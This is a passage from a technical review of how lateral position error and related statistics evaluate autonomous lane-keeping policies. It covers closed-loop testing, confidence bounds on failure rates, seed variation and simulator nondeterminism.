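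| Chauffeur, number of scenarios | Passed open-loop test | Failed open-loop test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed closed-loop test | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Failed closed-loop test | 57 | 15 | 72 |
| Total | 75 | 15 | 90 |

The open-loop and closed-loop tests disagreed in 152 cases. In 150 of them, the network passed the open-loop test but strayed a metre or more in the closed-loop one. In the other two, one scenario each for Autumn and Komanda, the network failed the open-loop test and passed the closed-loop one. Both were borderline, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car would have gone further out on a longer road.

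Those percentages probably overstate the problem. The team picked 2.5 degrees as the steering error that would take a car a metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That figure fits a car driving straight at 2.5 degrees to the lane. A car with a constant steering error keeps turning, so by the bicycle formula an error of only 0.6 to 0.7 degrees would take it as far. The open-loop limit was therefore about four times too lenient, and a stricter one would have failed more of the scenarios in which the car strayed.

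The one-way pattern is also less striking than it looks. The networks failed the closed-loop test in 224 of 270 cases (83%), which left few cases where an open-loop failure could have been paired with a closed-loop pass. Networks that failed the open-loop test also failed the closed-loop test 97% of the time, only moderately above the overall rate of 83%.

Other results from the study don't depend on the 2.5-degree limit. The rank correlation between mean steering error and maximum offset was below 0.5 for all three networks, so steering error poorly predicted which scenarios would produce the largest offsets. In one scenario, the steering error stayed under 1 degree in every image of the open-loop test, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres when the network drove.

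A closed-loop run could take 20 to 30 minutes of computing, so Ul Haq and colleagues also tried to find out when an open-loop test was enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, about 350 hours of simulation, and searched for conditions under which the two tests agree. The best rule they found was right 71% of the time.

### Evidence from full driving tasks

Two larger studies compared open-loop errors with success at driving through simulated towns. Neither used lateral offset as a metric, so they are better evidence for closed-loop testing in general than for this metric.

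In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to drive in the CARLA simulator and compared their steering errors with the share of trips they completed. In a town and weather not seen in training, the correlation between mean squared steering error and trip completion had a magnitude of 0.39 among the half of the models with the lowest steering errors. Using absolute error instead raised it to 0.61. Of two models with similar steering errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

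Codevilla and colleagues found no improvement from weighting errors by speed or adding them up over successive moments, although the formula suggests that both should help. One likely reason is that images recorded from a well-driven car don't show what the model would do after drifting. When they added images from two side-facing cameras to the test data, the correlation for squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.77. These images test something closer to recovery, which a closed-loop test checks directly.

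*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 model variants on 36 longer routes, averaging 1.5 kilometres. It used CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. Two error measures that had reached about 0.65 in the 2018 study reached 0.22 and 0.56. The studies differ in their outcomes and choice of models, so these figures don't measure a decline, but they do show that the earlier ones don't carry over to harder driving.

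Aich and colleagues then gave more weight to errors on images where the model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times with different units switched off at random and measuring how much its outputs varied. The correlation rose to 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure, and reached 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty with several separately trained networks instead. The gain was less consistent outdoors on a small radio-controlled car, where the unweighted error in steering and throttle tracked the Driving Score better. A good open-loop measure can help a developer decide which models to drive first, but even with a correlation of 0.80, a model that drives badly can rank near the top.

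### Lane detection and the path the car takes

In many commercial systems, one model finds the lane lines in the image and a conventional controller steers between them. Developers usually grade the model by accuracy, the share of points along a lane line that it places within 20 pixels of a human annotation. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, connected four such models to the controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and simulated one second of driving from each of 100 real highway clips. They scored each simulation by its largest lateral offset, then trained the models further on similar footage and repeated the test.

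| Model | Accuracy | Largest offset | Accuracy after more training | Largest offset after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 93% | 0.20 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 92% | 0.18 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 93% | 0.13 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 93% | 0.14 m |

Accuracy was a poor way to choose between PolyLaneNet and SCNN. Before the extra training, PolyLaneNet was 15 percentage points less accurate but kept the car a centimetre closer to the lane centre.

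A smaller offset is better, so a useful accuracy measure should correlate negatively with offset. Sato and Chen cite negative correlations of −0.55 or stronger, but argue from them that progress on accuracy may have made driving worse. The extra training is further evidence against their argument, because offsets fell by about a third in the two models whose accuracy rose, while the other two models hardly changed on either measure.

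Accuracy was a much worse predictor of offset when the researchers tried to fool the models by adding a patch to the simulated road, patterned to push the car to one side. The correlations between accuracy and offset were weak, from −0.27 to 0.08. PolyLaneNet strayed least, by 0.38 metres, although it was less accurate than SCNN, which strayed by 0.48 metres. This advantage disappeared after the extra training, when PolyLaneNet strayed by 0.54 metres and SCNN by 0.52 metres.

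Sato and Chen also tested a substitute for the full simulation that needs less computation. It uses the detected lines for one moment of steering, then simulates the car's return to the known lane centre. Under attack, its result had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the full driven offset for every model, so even this very short simulation of the car's movement was more informative than counting pixels.

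### Do people agree with the score?

Jahangirova and colleagues asked whether the measures they had collected from research on human drivers match people's opinions of a network's driving. They recorded DAVE-2, the network design of Bojarski and colleagues, on three tracks in the Udacity simulator, along with versions they had damaged to make the driving visibly bad. They cut the recordings into clips of 10 to 15 seconds, which 63 licensed drivers, mostly students and researchers, rated from 1 (very low quality) to 5 (excellent). After dropping two questionnaires whose raters barely agreed, they had average ratings for 96 clips.

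The table gives the correlation between each measure and the ratings. A negative number means that people gave lower ratings when the measure was higher.

| Measure | Lake track | Jungle track | Mountain track | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lateral position | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Maximum lateral position | −0.70 | −0.07 | −0.64 | −0.47 |
| Standard deviation of lateral position | −0.60 | −0.06 | −0.37 | 0.38 |
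| Line crossings | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.54 |

Over all clips, mean lateral position correlated more strongly with the ratings than any of the other 25 measures did, including counts of crashes and line crossings. Its correlation was −0.64, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation in the ratings. The mean may do better here than in a long test because a large excursion strongly affects the average of a 10-second clip.

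The result was weaker on the Jungle track, which is narrow and hilly with sharp bends and poor visibility. Variation in braking had the strongest correlation there, at −0.57. There were only 21 Jungle clips, so the exact figures are uncertain, but lane position may well matter less to viewers when speed control is harder. Oddly, the correlation for the standard deviation is negative on each track but positive over all clips. Pooling tracks with different typical ratings or a misprint could cause this, but Jahangirova and colleagues don't comment on it.

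About half of the clips showed driving by a damaged network, so the correlation of −0.64 partly reflects the contrast between good and obviously bad driving. The correlation is weaker evidence that people would notice a difference between two competent policies with mean offsets of, say, 10 and 15 centimetres. Agreement among the raters was also only fair by the usual standard, and they judged how good the driving looked rather than how likely it was to end in a crash.

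### Finding damaged networks before they leave the lane

The same team tested whether the measures could detect damage that had not yet caused a failure. They made 50 damaged versions each of DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, for example by altering some of the network's weights or corrupting its training, and discarded every version that crashed or crossed a line. The remaining 28 versions of DAVE-2 and 33 of Chauffeur would all have had perfect scores on a count of lane departures.

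Jahangirova and colleagues set an upper limit for each measure based on how DAVE-2 and its damaged versions drove on the Lake track, then applied those limits to Chauffeur. They counted a damaged network as caught if it exceeded any limit in at least one section of the track. A false alarm was a section where the undamaged Chauffeur exceeded a limit.

Variation in braking, used alone, detected one of the 33 damaged networks. Variation in braking and maximum lateral position together detected all 33, with false alarms in 7% of sections. No larger set of measures detected all 33 with fewer false alarms.

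This result depends heavily on where the limits are. The team had to accept limits that the undamaged DAVE-2 exceeded in 11% of sections to reach it. When they allowed only 7%, the same two measures caught 16 of the 33 with no false alarms, and when they allowed none, the measures caught two. The team didn't try lateral position without braking, so its separate contribution is unclear. Still, adding it improved the results greatly, which suggests that the offset can reveal worse steering while a car is still inside its lane. That makes it useful for comparing versions of a policy during development, when departures may be too rare to count.

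### Lane position and crashes

A car has to leave its lane before it can run off the road or hit a vehicle that stays in the next lane. If the maximum offset in a run stays well inside the lane margin, neither crash can have happened in that run. This is the strongest connection between the metric and safety, but it holds only for the maximum offset and only for the runs that took place.

None of the experiments above tested whether a lower average offset predicts fewer crashes. To do that, researchers would need to follow policies with different offsets over enough driving to compare their crash rates. Ul Haq and colleagues measured how far cars strayed, and Jahangirova and colleagues excluded from their damage test the networks that crashed. Codevilla and colleagues and Aich and colleagues counted simulated collisions, but compared them with errors in a model's outputs, not with lateral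 offset.

Research on human drivers links lateral error to crash risk only indirectly. Alcohol makes people weave more, and it also makes them more likely to crash, partly because it slows their reactions and impairs their judgement. Weaving is therefore a reasonable warning sign in a person. In a lane-keeping policy, weaving and crashes don't share this cause. A network could weave because of a quirk in how it reads lane markings and still leave plenty of room on both sides. Another could hold a perfect line but be unable to respond to a stopped car. A low lateral error is therefore weak evidence of a low crash risk, though it is fairly strong evidence of good lane tracking.

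The human ratings can't fill this gap, because the clips showed no other traffic. Jahangirova and colleagues had to drop every measure involving other vehicles or pedestrians, including the distance to the car ahead and the number of collisions with other road users. Lateral position ranked first only among the measures that apply on an empty road.

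## What a few random runs can establish

A lateral position error comes from a limited set of runs, and a fresh set would give a different figure. Ten runs can give a usable estimate of a policy's mean error, but they can't show that the policy rarely fails. A policy that leaves its lane in one run out of 50 has an 82% chance of completing ten runs without a departure.

### Estimating the mean error

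Suppose a policy drives ten randomly chosen routes, and the tester computes the mean absolute offset of each run. The ten figures average 0.20 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.08 metres between runs. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in that average. It is a range produced by a method that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated tests. For n runs with average $\bar x$ and standard deviation s, it is

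$$\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where t is a multiplier that grows when n is small, because s is then a poor estimate too. For ten runs t is 2.26, and the interval is about 0.14 to 0.26 metres. For three runs t is 4.30, and the same average and standard deviation would give an interval from about zero to 0.40 metres.

An interval of 0.14 to 0.26 metres is narrow enough to tell a steady policy from a poor one. Comparing two good policies takes far more driving. If their true means differ by δ, each needs about

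$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With s at 0.08 metres and δ at 0.02, each policy needs about 250 runs. With ten runs each, the test would detect the difference less than 10% of the time, and the worse policy would get the better score in about 29% of comparisons.

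The tester needs fewer routes if both policies drive the same ones, because a hard route then raises both errors and the tester can analyse the difference on each route. If the two policies' errors have a correlation of r across routes, the number needed is about 250 × (1 − r), or 50 routes for a correlation of 0.8.

Published comparisons often rest on only a few runs. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers with Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation* (2026) compares controllers tuned to imitate individual drivers with a standard one, using five runs per condition with real hardware connected to a simulator. For one driver, tuning cut the root mean square difference from the driver's path from 0.175 to 0.106 metres in one condition, but only from 0.136 to 0.130 metres in another. Five runs of each controller would be enough to reliably detect the 6-millimetre difference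 in the second condition only if repeated runs varied by about 3 millimetres or less.

### Why frames don't count as runs

A one-minute run at 20 steps a second yields 1,200 offsets. A car can hardly move sideways in a twentieth of a second, so each offset is nearly the same as the last. The offsets are therefore not independent, and the n used in the formula should be smaller than 1,200.

A simple model of this is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Each reading's distance from the average equals ρ times the previous reading's, plus fresh random noise. For a long series, n such readings carry as much information about the average as

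$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0.98, the 1,200 frames are worth about 12, and an interval that treats them as independent is ten times too narrow. Recording twice as often doesn't help. The correlation between neighbouring frames rises to 0.99, and the 2,400 frames are still worth about 12.

Even those 12 come from a single run, with one route, one starting position and one kind of weather, so a longer recording of the same drive doesn't show how the policy performs under other conditions. The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number and compute the interval from those numbers.

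*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms that move objects between bins, handles the same problem by resampling whole runs. This method, called the bootstrap, draws runs at random from the recorded set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. Doing this 1,000 times shows how much the score varies. A run averages about 4.4 placements, but the placement times within a run have a correlation of roughly 0.7, so together they carry less information than one and a half independent placements.

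### Bounding the failure rate

A failure rate needs a different calculation, because a test with no failures has no spread from which to compute an interval. Let p be the probability that a run ends in a lane departure. If runs are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

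A policy with a higher failure rate than this would produce a clean record less than one time in 20.

| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a policy failing one run in 50 passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 94% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | practically none |

If none of n random runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. Ruling out a failure rate above 2% at that confidence level therefore takes about 150 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

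In the VLM-CASE study, the controller that adapted to snow finished all 18 of its runs on an empty snowy road, while the other two controllers each failed 12 of 18. This is good evidence that the new controller improves on the other two. It is still poor evidence that the controller is reliable, because the upper bound on the failure rate after 18 clean runs is 15%. On the wet night, it succeeded in 18 runs and another controller succeeded in 17, a difference that could easily be luck.

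The bound applies per run, so the corresponding bound per kilometre also depends on how long each run is. Ten 500-metre runs without a departure cover 5 kilometres. If departures are equally likely anywhere along the road, that result is compatible with one departure every 1.7 kilometres on average. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tests vision-based driving with 100 runs per environment, a large number by the field's standards. Each run lasts 200 frames at 30 frames a second, so the 100 runs total 11 minutes of driving.

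Repeating the same drive adds less evidence than the formula implies. Ghalan and colleagues drove three laps for each combination of policy and visibility condition, and counted a lap as failed if the car left its lane at any point. The team says the repeats helped with debugging by exposing many internal errors. But all three laps followed the same road, so they can't count as three roads drawn at random.

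Ghalan and colleagues also cite an estimate that a test would need to cover about 6.6 billion kilometres to show a reduction in deaths on an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Lane departures in simulation are useful partly because they happen often enough to count.

### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning. Its upper bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

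$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05 .$$

When k is zero, only the first term remains, and the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound. One failure in ten runs gives an upper bound of 39%. One failure in 100 runs gives 4.7%, and two failures in 100 give 6.2%.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) builds an acceptance test on this bound for policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. A run fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit, so a policy can't improve its score by stopping early. Each run uses a newly drawn starting state and new noise because the bound requires independent runs. The paper calculates how many runs are needed to certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. The last column below gives the numbers for 95% confidence.

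| Failures seen | Runs needed at 90% confidence | Runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 77 | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 |

A policy near the threshold needs many more runs. With 100 failures, it needs 2,275 runs to pass at 90% confidence, a failure rate of 4.4%. GS and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a few runs and adding more only while a pass still looks possible.

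One study tested robot policies in simulation, with 10,000 runs per noise setting. Without added noise, a policy for a small wheeled robot failed in 4.60% of its runs, but it missed the 5% threshold because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%. The team was testing nine noise settings and wanted 90% confidence that all nine bounds held together, so it divided the permitted 10% chance of error by nine. If the team had tested this setting alone, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. A tester who checks a lane-keeping policy in nine kinds of weather must also choose whether the confidence level applies to each bound separately or to all nine together.

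### Why a low mean is weak evidence about rare failures

One hypothetical policy never fails, and its runs have a mean offset of 0.20 metres. A second drives identically except that one run in 50 fails, with a mean offset of 0.50 metres, which raises the policy's overall mean to 0.206 metres. If runs otherwise vary by 0.08 metres as before, detecting that 6-millimetre difference would take roughly 3,000 runs of each policy, but 149 runs of the second policy would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

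*Lao Siji* (2026) adapts OpenPilot to closed-loop driving in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Four changes to the training recipe made no detectable difference to the mean score, but each added between 3 and 18 zero scores for failures the policy caused.

The largest offset from a few runs is weak evidence of how far the policy can drift. With 95% confidence, the worst of ten runs is worse than at least 74% of all the runs the policy might produce, so up to 26% could be worse than anything the tester saw. The tester needs 59 runs to have the same confidence that the worst one is beyond the 95th percentile.

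### How many runs do researchers use?

The best data on how many trials papers run and how they report them come from robot manipulation. The same arithmetic applies to its success rates as to lane departures, though manipulation trials are usually run on physical robots and cost more. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) found that only 70 of 113 papers stated how many trials their success rates were based on, though the survey could have missed some, so this count may be slightly low. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 papers on robots controlled by vision-language models and similar policies. These papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. If a policy succeeds in seven out of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 40% to 89%.

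Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) ran each policy ten times per task in *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks for robot arms. Ten runs give a margin of about 30 percentage points either way for a success rate near 50%, and 19 points near 90%. They therefore compare policies only on totals across tasks, and advise at least 100 runs per task to compare policies on single tasks or detect differences smaller than 10 points.

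That advice is a reasonable minimum for estimating one success rate, where 100 runs reduce the margins to 10 and 6 points, but it isn't enough for detecting small differences between policies. If two policies each succeed about half the time, the difference between their measured success rates has a margin of 14 points with 100 runs each. Detecting a true difference of 10 points with 80% power takes nearly 400 runs each.

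The formula behind RoboLab's margins assumes that the observed rate follows a bell curve. This approximation is also unreliable near 0% and 100%, where margins matter most for safety testing. After ten successes in ten runs, for example, it gives a margin of zero. GS and colleagues chose Clopper–Pearson because of this unreliability.

Arkhangelskiy recommends far more than 10 or 20 runs, though some of the figures need correcting. *PhAIL* gives about 380 runs for a margin of error of 5 points at a success rate of 70%, but that is the number needed at 50%, and about 320 are enough at 70%. It gives 600 to 1,500 pairs of runs for detecting a 5-point difference between two policies tested under matched conditions, but the formula printed with those figures yields about 310 to 780.

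### Variation between training seeds

The same network trained twice on the same data will drive differently each time, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Variation between seeds is separate from variation between runs of one trained network, so more runs don't reduce it.

Suppose the tester trains S networks and drives each one R times. If network means vary with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ and runs of one network with $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the standard error of the overall mean is

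$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S\,R}} .$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 5 centimetres between networks trained with different seeds and 8 centimetres between drives of the same network. Driving one network 250 times then gives a standard error of 5.0 centimetres, nearly all of it from the choice of seed. Driving five networks 50 times each reduces the standard error to 2.3 centimetres with the same amount of driving.

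The right calculation depends on the claim. A company that will put one particular network in its cars needs to test only that network. A paper that claims one training method beats another needs results from several seeds per method. GS and colleagues trained one network per algorithm and drove it 10,000 times in each setting. Their bounds are therefore precise for those networks but don't establish whether retraining would produce equally good ones.

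In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained driving agents in two CARLA towns and tested them in two others, with five seeds per method and 60 runs per trained agent in each test town. Their best method completed 85.6% of runs in Town04, with an interval of 84.0% to 87.2% computed from the five agents' averages.

That interval is surprisingly narrow. If the 300 runs were independent draws from all the town's routes, chance alone would produce a margin of about 4 points instead of 1.6. The interval is probably narrow because all five agents drove the same fixed pool of routes, so it reflects how much retraining changes the result on those routes but leaves out the effect of choosing different ones.

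Some papers combine variation between routes and variation between trained networks in one number. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) averages the mean absolute offset in CARLA over routes and three random seeds, then reports the mean with a standard deviation. Readers can't tell from this alone whether a large standard deviation comes from a few hard routes or from one badly trained network. The simulator can also add variation. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) treats every run as a separate random draw because outcomes differ even when the traffic seed is the same.

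### Comparing policies with fewer runs

Matching the test conditions is the easiest improvement to make in a simulator, where repeating a route takes no extra setup. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* gives all models in a comparison the same routes and random seeds and then tests the differences run by run. It also applies the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

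A sequential test saves runs by letting the tester stop as soon as the evidence is clear. It sets stricter stopping limits in advance because applying an ordinary test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate. With ten equally spaced looks at the data, two identical policies would appear to differ about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

In the classic version, the tester updates the odds after each run. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 10%, with a 5% chance of error either way. Each clean run multiplies the odds in favour of 10% by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and each failure multiplies them by 0.10/0.02, or 5. The tester accepts the policy when the odds fall to 1 to 19 and rejects it when they reach 19 to 1. This means accepting after 35 clean runs in a row, or rejecting after two failures in the first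 five runs. A policy with a true failure rate of 2% needs about 50 runs on average, compared with about 90 in a test of fixed size.

Arkhangelskiy cites STEP, a sequential method for comparing robot policies, but reduces the number of runs needed in a different way. A pass-or-fail score discards most of what happened in a run, so *PhAIL* compares the whole distribution of completion times. Its test statistic is the largest gap between two policies' cumulative curves, which show the share of placements finished by each moment. This test distinguished one pair of policies with 25 runs per object and another with 30, while success rates at a fixed time limit couldn't reliably separate either pair with 30. The two most similar policies remained indistinguishable.

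A tester could compare lane-keeping policies in the same way, using the distribution of each policy's errors across runs. This method is limited as a safety test because it can show that two distributions differ without showing which policy is better, and because it mainly detects differences that affect many runs. If a policy fails one run in 50, those failures shift its cumulative curve by at most 2 percentage points.

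### Measuring the worst runs directly

*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* examines the tail of the error distribution. Its four lane keepers each drove a double left turn in CARLA 1,000 times. The car started up to a metre to either side of the path and up to 23 degrees off its heading, with random noise in the steering. The team recorded the largest offset in each run and counted anything above 3.5 metres as 3.5.

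Two of the controllers received incomplete or estimated information about the car's state and exceeded the 2.25-metre limit in most runs. The other two received the full state. One learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, a mathematical condition, learned from demonstrations, that is meant to keep the car within a safe region.

The paper uses two measures of tail risk. Value-at-risk at the 85% level is the offset that 85% of runs stay below. Conditional value-at-risk is the average offset over the remaining 15%, so it also reflects how bad the worst runs are. The paper reports both relative to the 2.25-metre limit, so adding 2.25 converts its figures to offsets. The ranges below are lower and upper bounds at 99% confidence.

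| Largest offset in a run | Imitation | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.64 to 2.00 m | 1.51 to 1.88 m |
| Value-at-risk, 85% | 1.99 to 2.08 m | 2.13 to 2.39 m |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 85% | −0.10 to 3.69 m | 0.28 to 4.07 m |
| Share of runs over the limit | 2.5% | 13.7% |

The barrier-function controller looks better than imitation on the mean, but the ranges overlap, so its advantage isn't certain even after 1,000 runs. It looks worse in the tail, where the ranges for value-at-risk don't overlap.

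Conditional value-at-risk is the measure closest to what a safety tester wants, but its bounds are useless here. An offset capped at 3.5 metres has to lie between 0 and 3.5, and the range for the imitation controller is wider than that. To get the upper bound, the team adds a margin to the average of the worst recorded runs:

$$\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{N(1-\beta)}}\;(b-a).$$

Here N is the number of runs, 1 − β the share of runs in the tail, δ the permitted chance of error, and b − a the range of possible values. With 1,000 runs, a tail of 15%, a δ of 0.01 and a range of 3.5 metres, the margin is 1.53 metres. Cutting it to 10 centimetres would take about 230,000 runs. The formula requires so many runs because it assumes nothing about the distribution beyond its range.

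The paper's upper bounds for value-at-risk at the 95% level don't have the stated 99% confidence. To allow for sampling error, the method uses a percentile above the 95th, and with 1,000 runs the allowance is 5.15 percentage points. The bound would therefore have to be the 100.15th percentile, which doesn't exist. The formula needs at least 1,060 runs to give a bound at that level.

Counting failures separates the two controllers more convincingly than any of the tail measures. The imitation controller exceeded the limit in 25 runs and the barrier-function controller in 137, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The count doesn't measure how far the car went over the limit, but it requires far fewer runs and no assumption about the range.

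The result changed when the team excluded the first ten seconds of each run. The barrier-function controller then never exceeded the limit, and at least 90% of its runs stayed within 1.33 metres, compared with 2.17 metres for the imitation controller. Its largest errors had occurred while it recovered from a poor starting position. Which controller is safer therefore depends on how often the car starts out of position, which the team set when it designed the test.

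### The distribution behind the interval

A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of runs, but it applies only to the distribution that produced them. More runs from that distribution narrow the interval but don't extend it to another distribution. Khanzada and Kwon's agents, whose interval in Town04 was 84.0% to 87.2%, completed only 36.6% of runs in Town03. The weather was the same and there was no other traffic, so the main difference was the road layout.

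The overall failure rate depends on the mix of conditions, even when the test includes all of them. Suppose a policy fails 1% of its runs on dry roads and 30% on wet ones. Its overall failure rate is 1.6% if 2% of the test runs are wet, and 6.8% if 20% are. With the drier mix, a test of 100 random runs has a 13% chance of including no wet roads. This is one reason testers also use directed search and rare-event simulation to look for failures.

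## Why the same test drive can give different results

Runs differ when the tester draws new routes or starting positions, but they can also differ when the tester repeats the same road, start, weather and policy. A simulator is deterministic if identical inputs always produce an identical drive. Many driving simulators aren't, so a test can pass on one repetition and fail on the next, which software engineers call a flaky test.

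Some variation is deliberate. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of a simulated laser scanner that occasionally drops weak readings. Background drivers may also make random choices. Reusing the random seed makes these choices identical in every repetition. Unintended variation comes from how the computer executes the program, and fixing the seed doesn't remove it.

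### How small differences arise and grow

CARLA runs on a game engine called Unreal Engine. A game engine repeatedly reads inputs, moves objects and draws the picture. Many games set the length of each movement step to the time the previous picture took to draw, which keeps play smooth on any computer. In a driving test that does this, the step lengths change when the computer is busy, so the simulated drive comes out slightly different.

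A fixed step length removes that cause but leaves others. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) review them in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. The engine splits its work between processor cores, and the order in which they finish can change from run to run. This order can affect the result because computers round their arithmetic. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the order stayed the same, the rounding errors would be the same in every run.

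Timing between the simulator and the policy can vary too, so the policy may receive a slightly different image at the same step. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) also noticed that CARLA and BeamNG add random noise to each camera frame. They saw no randomness in the neural networks, so they attributed the variation to the simulator or to its exchange of data with the driving program.

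A closed-loop test can magnify these differences, just as it can magnify small steering errors. Let $d_t$ be the sideways distance between two repetitions of a drive at step t. A simple model is

$$d_{t+1}=a\,d_t+e_t ,$$

where $e_t$ is the new difference that the simulator adds and a is the factor by which the policy's steering shrinks or enlarges the old one. A policy that steers back towards the lane centre has an a below 1. If a is 0.95 and the simulator adds at most 1 millimetre per step, two drives that start together never get more than 2 centimetres apart. If a is 1.01, a single difference of 1 millimetre grows to a metre in about 35 seconds at 20 steps a second. The same policy may have a low a on a straight road and a high one in a sharp bend, where the lane markings are about to leave the camera's view.

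### Variation in the car's path

Chance and colleagues measured how much road users' paths vary between runs in CARLA when no learned policy is involved. Cars and pedestrians followed preset waypoints through a T-junction, with time steps fixed at 0.05 seconds. They repeated each of six scenes 1,000 times and used other programs to load the computer's processors by up to 95%. At each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across repetitions, and reported the largest value.

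| Scene | Whole run, any load | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |

The two scenes with only pedestrians had almost no variation. The figures for cars include differences along the road as well as across it, so they aren't lateral offsets. Collisions had the largest effect, and in one scene a car that wasn't involved in the collision began to vary about five seconds later.

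The right-hand column is the closest to a lane-keeping test on an empty road, which involves no collisions. A variation of under 1 centimetre is tiny compared with a lane margin of 85 centimetres. However, these cars steered by known coordinates rather than camera images, so the experiment did not test whether a learned policy would magnify the variation.

Large deviations can also be rare. In early trials, 997 of 1,000 repetitions agreed almost perfectly, and the other three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. A test with only ten repetitions would probably have included none of those three.

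### When the verdict changes

A score can vary without changing the result of a test. If the limit is 0.85 metres, a car whose maximum offset varies between 0.28 and 0.33 metres passes every time, while one whose maximum offset varies between 0.83 and 0.88 metres sometimes fails. Amini and colleagues therefore measured variation in the score, which they call soft flakiness, separately from switches between pass and fail, which they call hard flakiness. They ran 1,000 random tests in each of four set-ups and 100 in the slowest one, repeating each test ten times.

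Pylot combines several neural networks with a conventional controller, while Transfuser uses a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands. The table gives their results for the requirement to stay in the lane.

| Simulator and driver | Road | Score varied | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | Town with traffic | 8% | 6% |
| CARLA, Pylot | Town with traffic | 23% | 1.2% |
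| CARLA, Transfuser | Town with traffic | 94% | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | Town with traffic | 67% | 67% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | Empty single-lane road | 13% | 0.9% |

A score counts as varied if it changed by more than 5% of the largest change in that set-up. This threshold differs between set-ups, so the percentages in that column are hard to compare between rows. The town tests also had requirements for distance from other vehicles, distance from fixed objects, and reaching the destination. Across all requirements, scores varied in 4% to 98% of tests. On each set-up's worst requirement, verdicts changed in 1% to 74% of tests.

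Of the five set-ups, the one limited to lane keeping had the fewest changed verdicts, which counts in favour of lateral position error as a metric. With the same simulator and driver, verdicts on lane position changed in 669 of 1,000 tests in the town and in nine on the empty road. One likely reason is that nothing else moves on an empty road. In traffic, a car that arrives a fraction of a second later may have to brake for another vehicle, after which the two drives have little in common. On an empty road, steering back towards the centre tends to remove small differences between drives.

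Traffic may not explain the whole gap. The town route also included a lane change, which makes staying within the rules harder, and Amini and colleagues couldn't keep the models of the other vehicles fixed in BeamNG. The lane-position verdicts for Pylot changed almost as rarely in a busy town as those for BeamNG's built-in driver did on the empty road. The team didn't test Transfuser on an empty road, though it is more like a learned lane-keeping policy than the built-in driver is.

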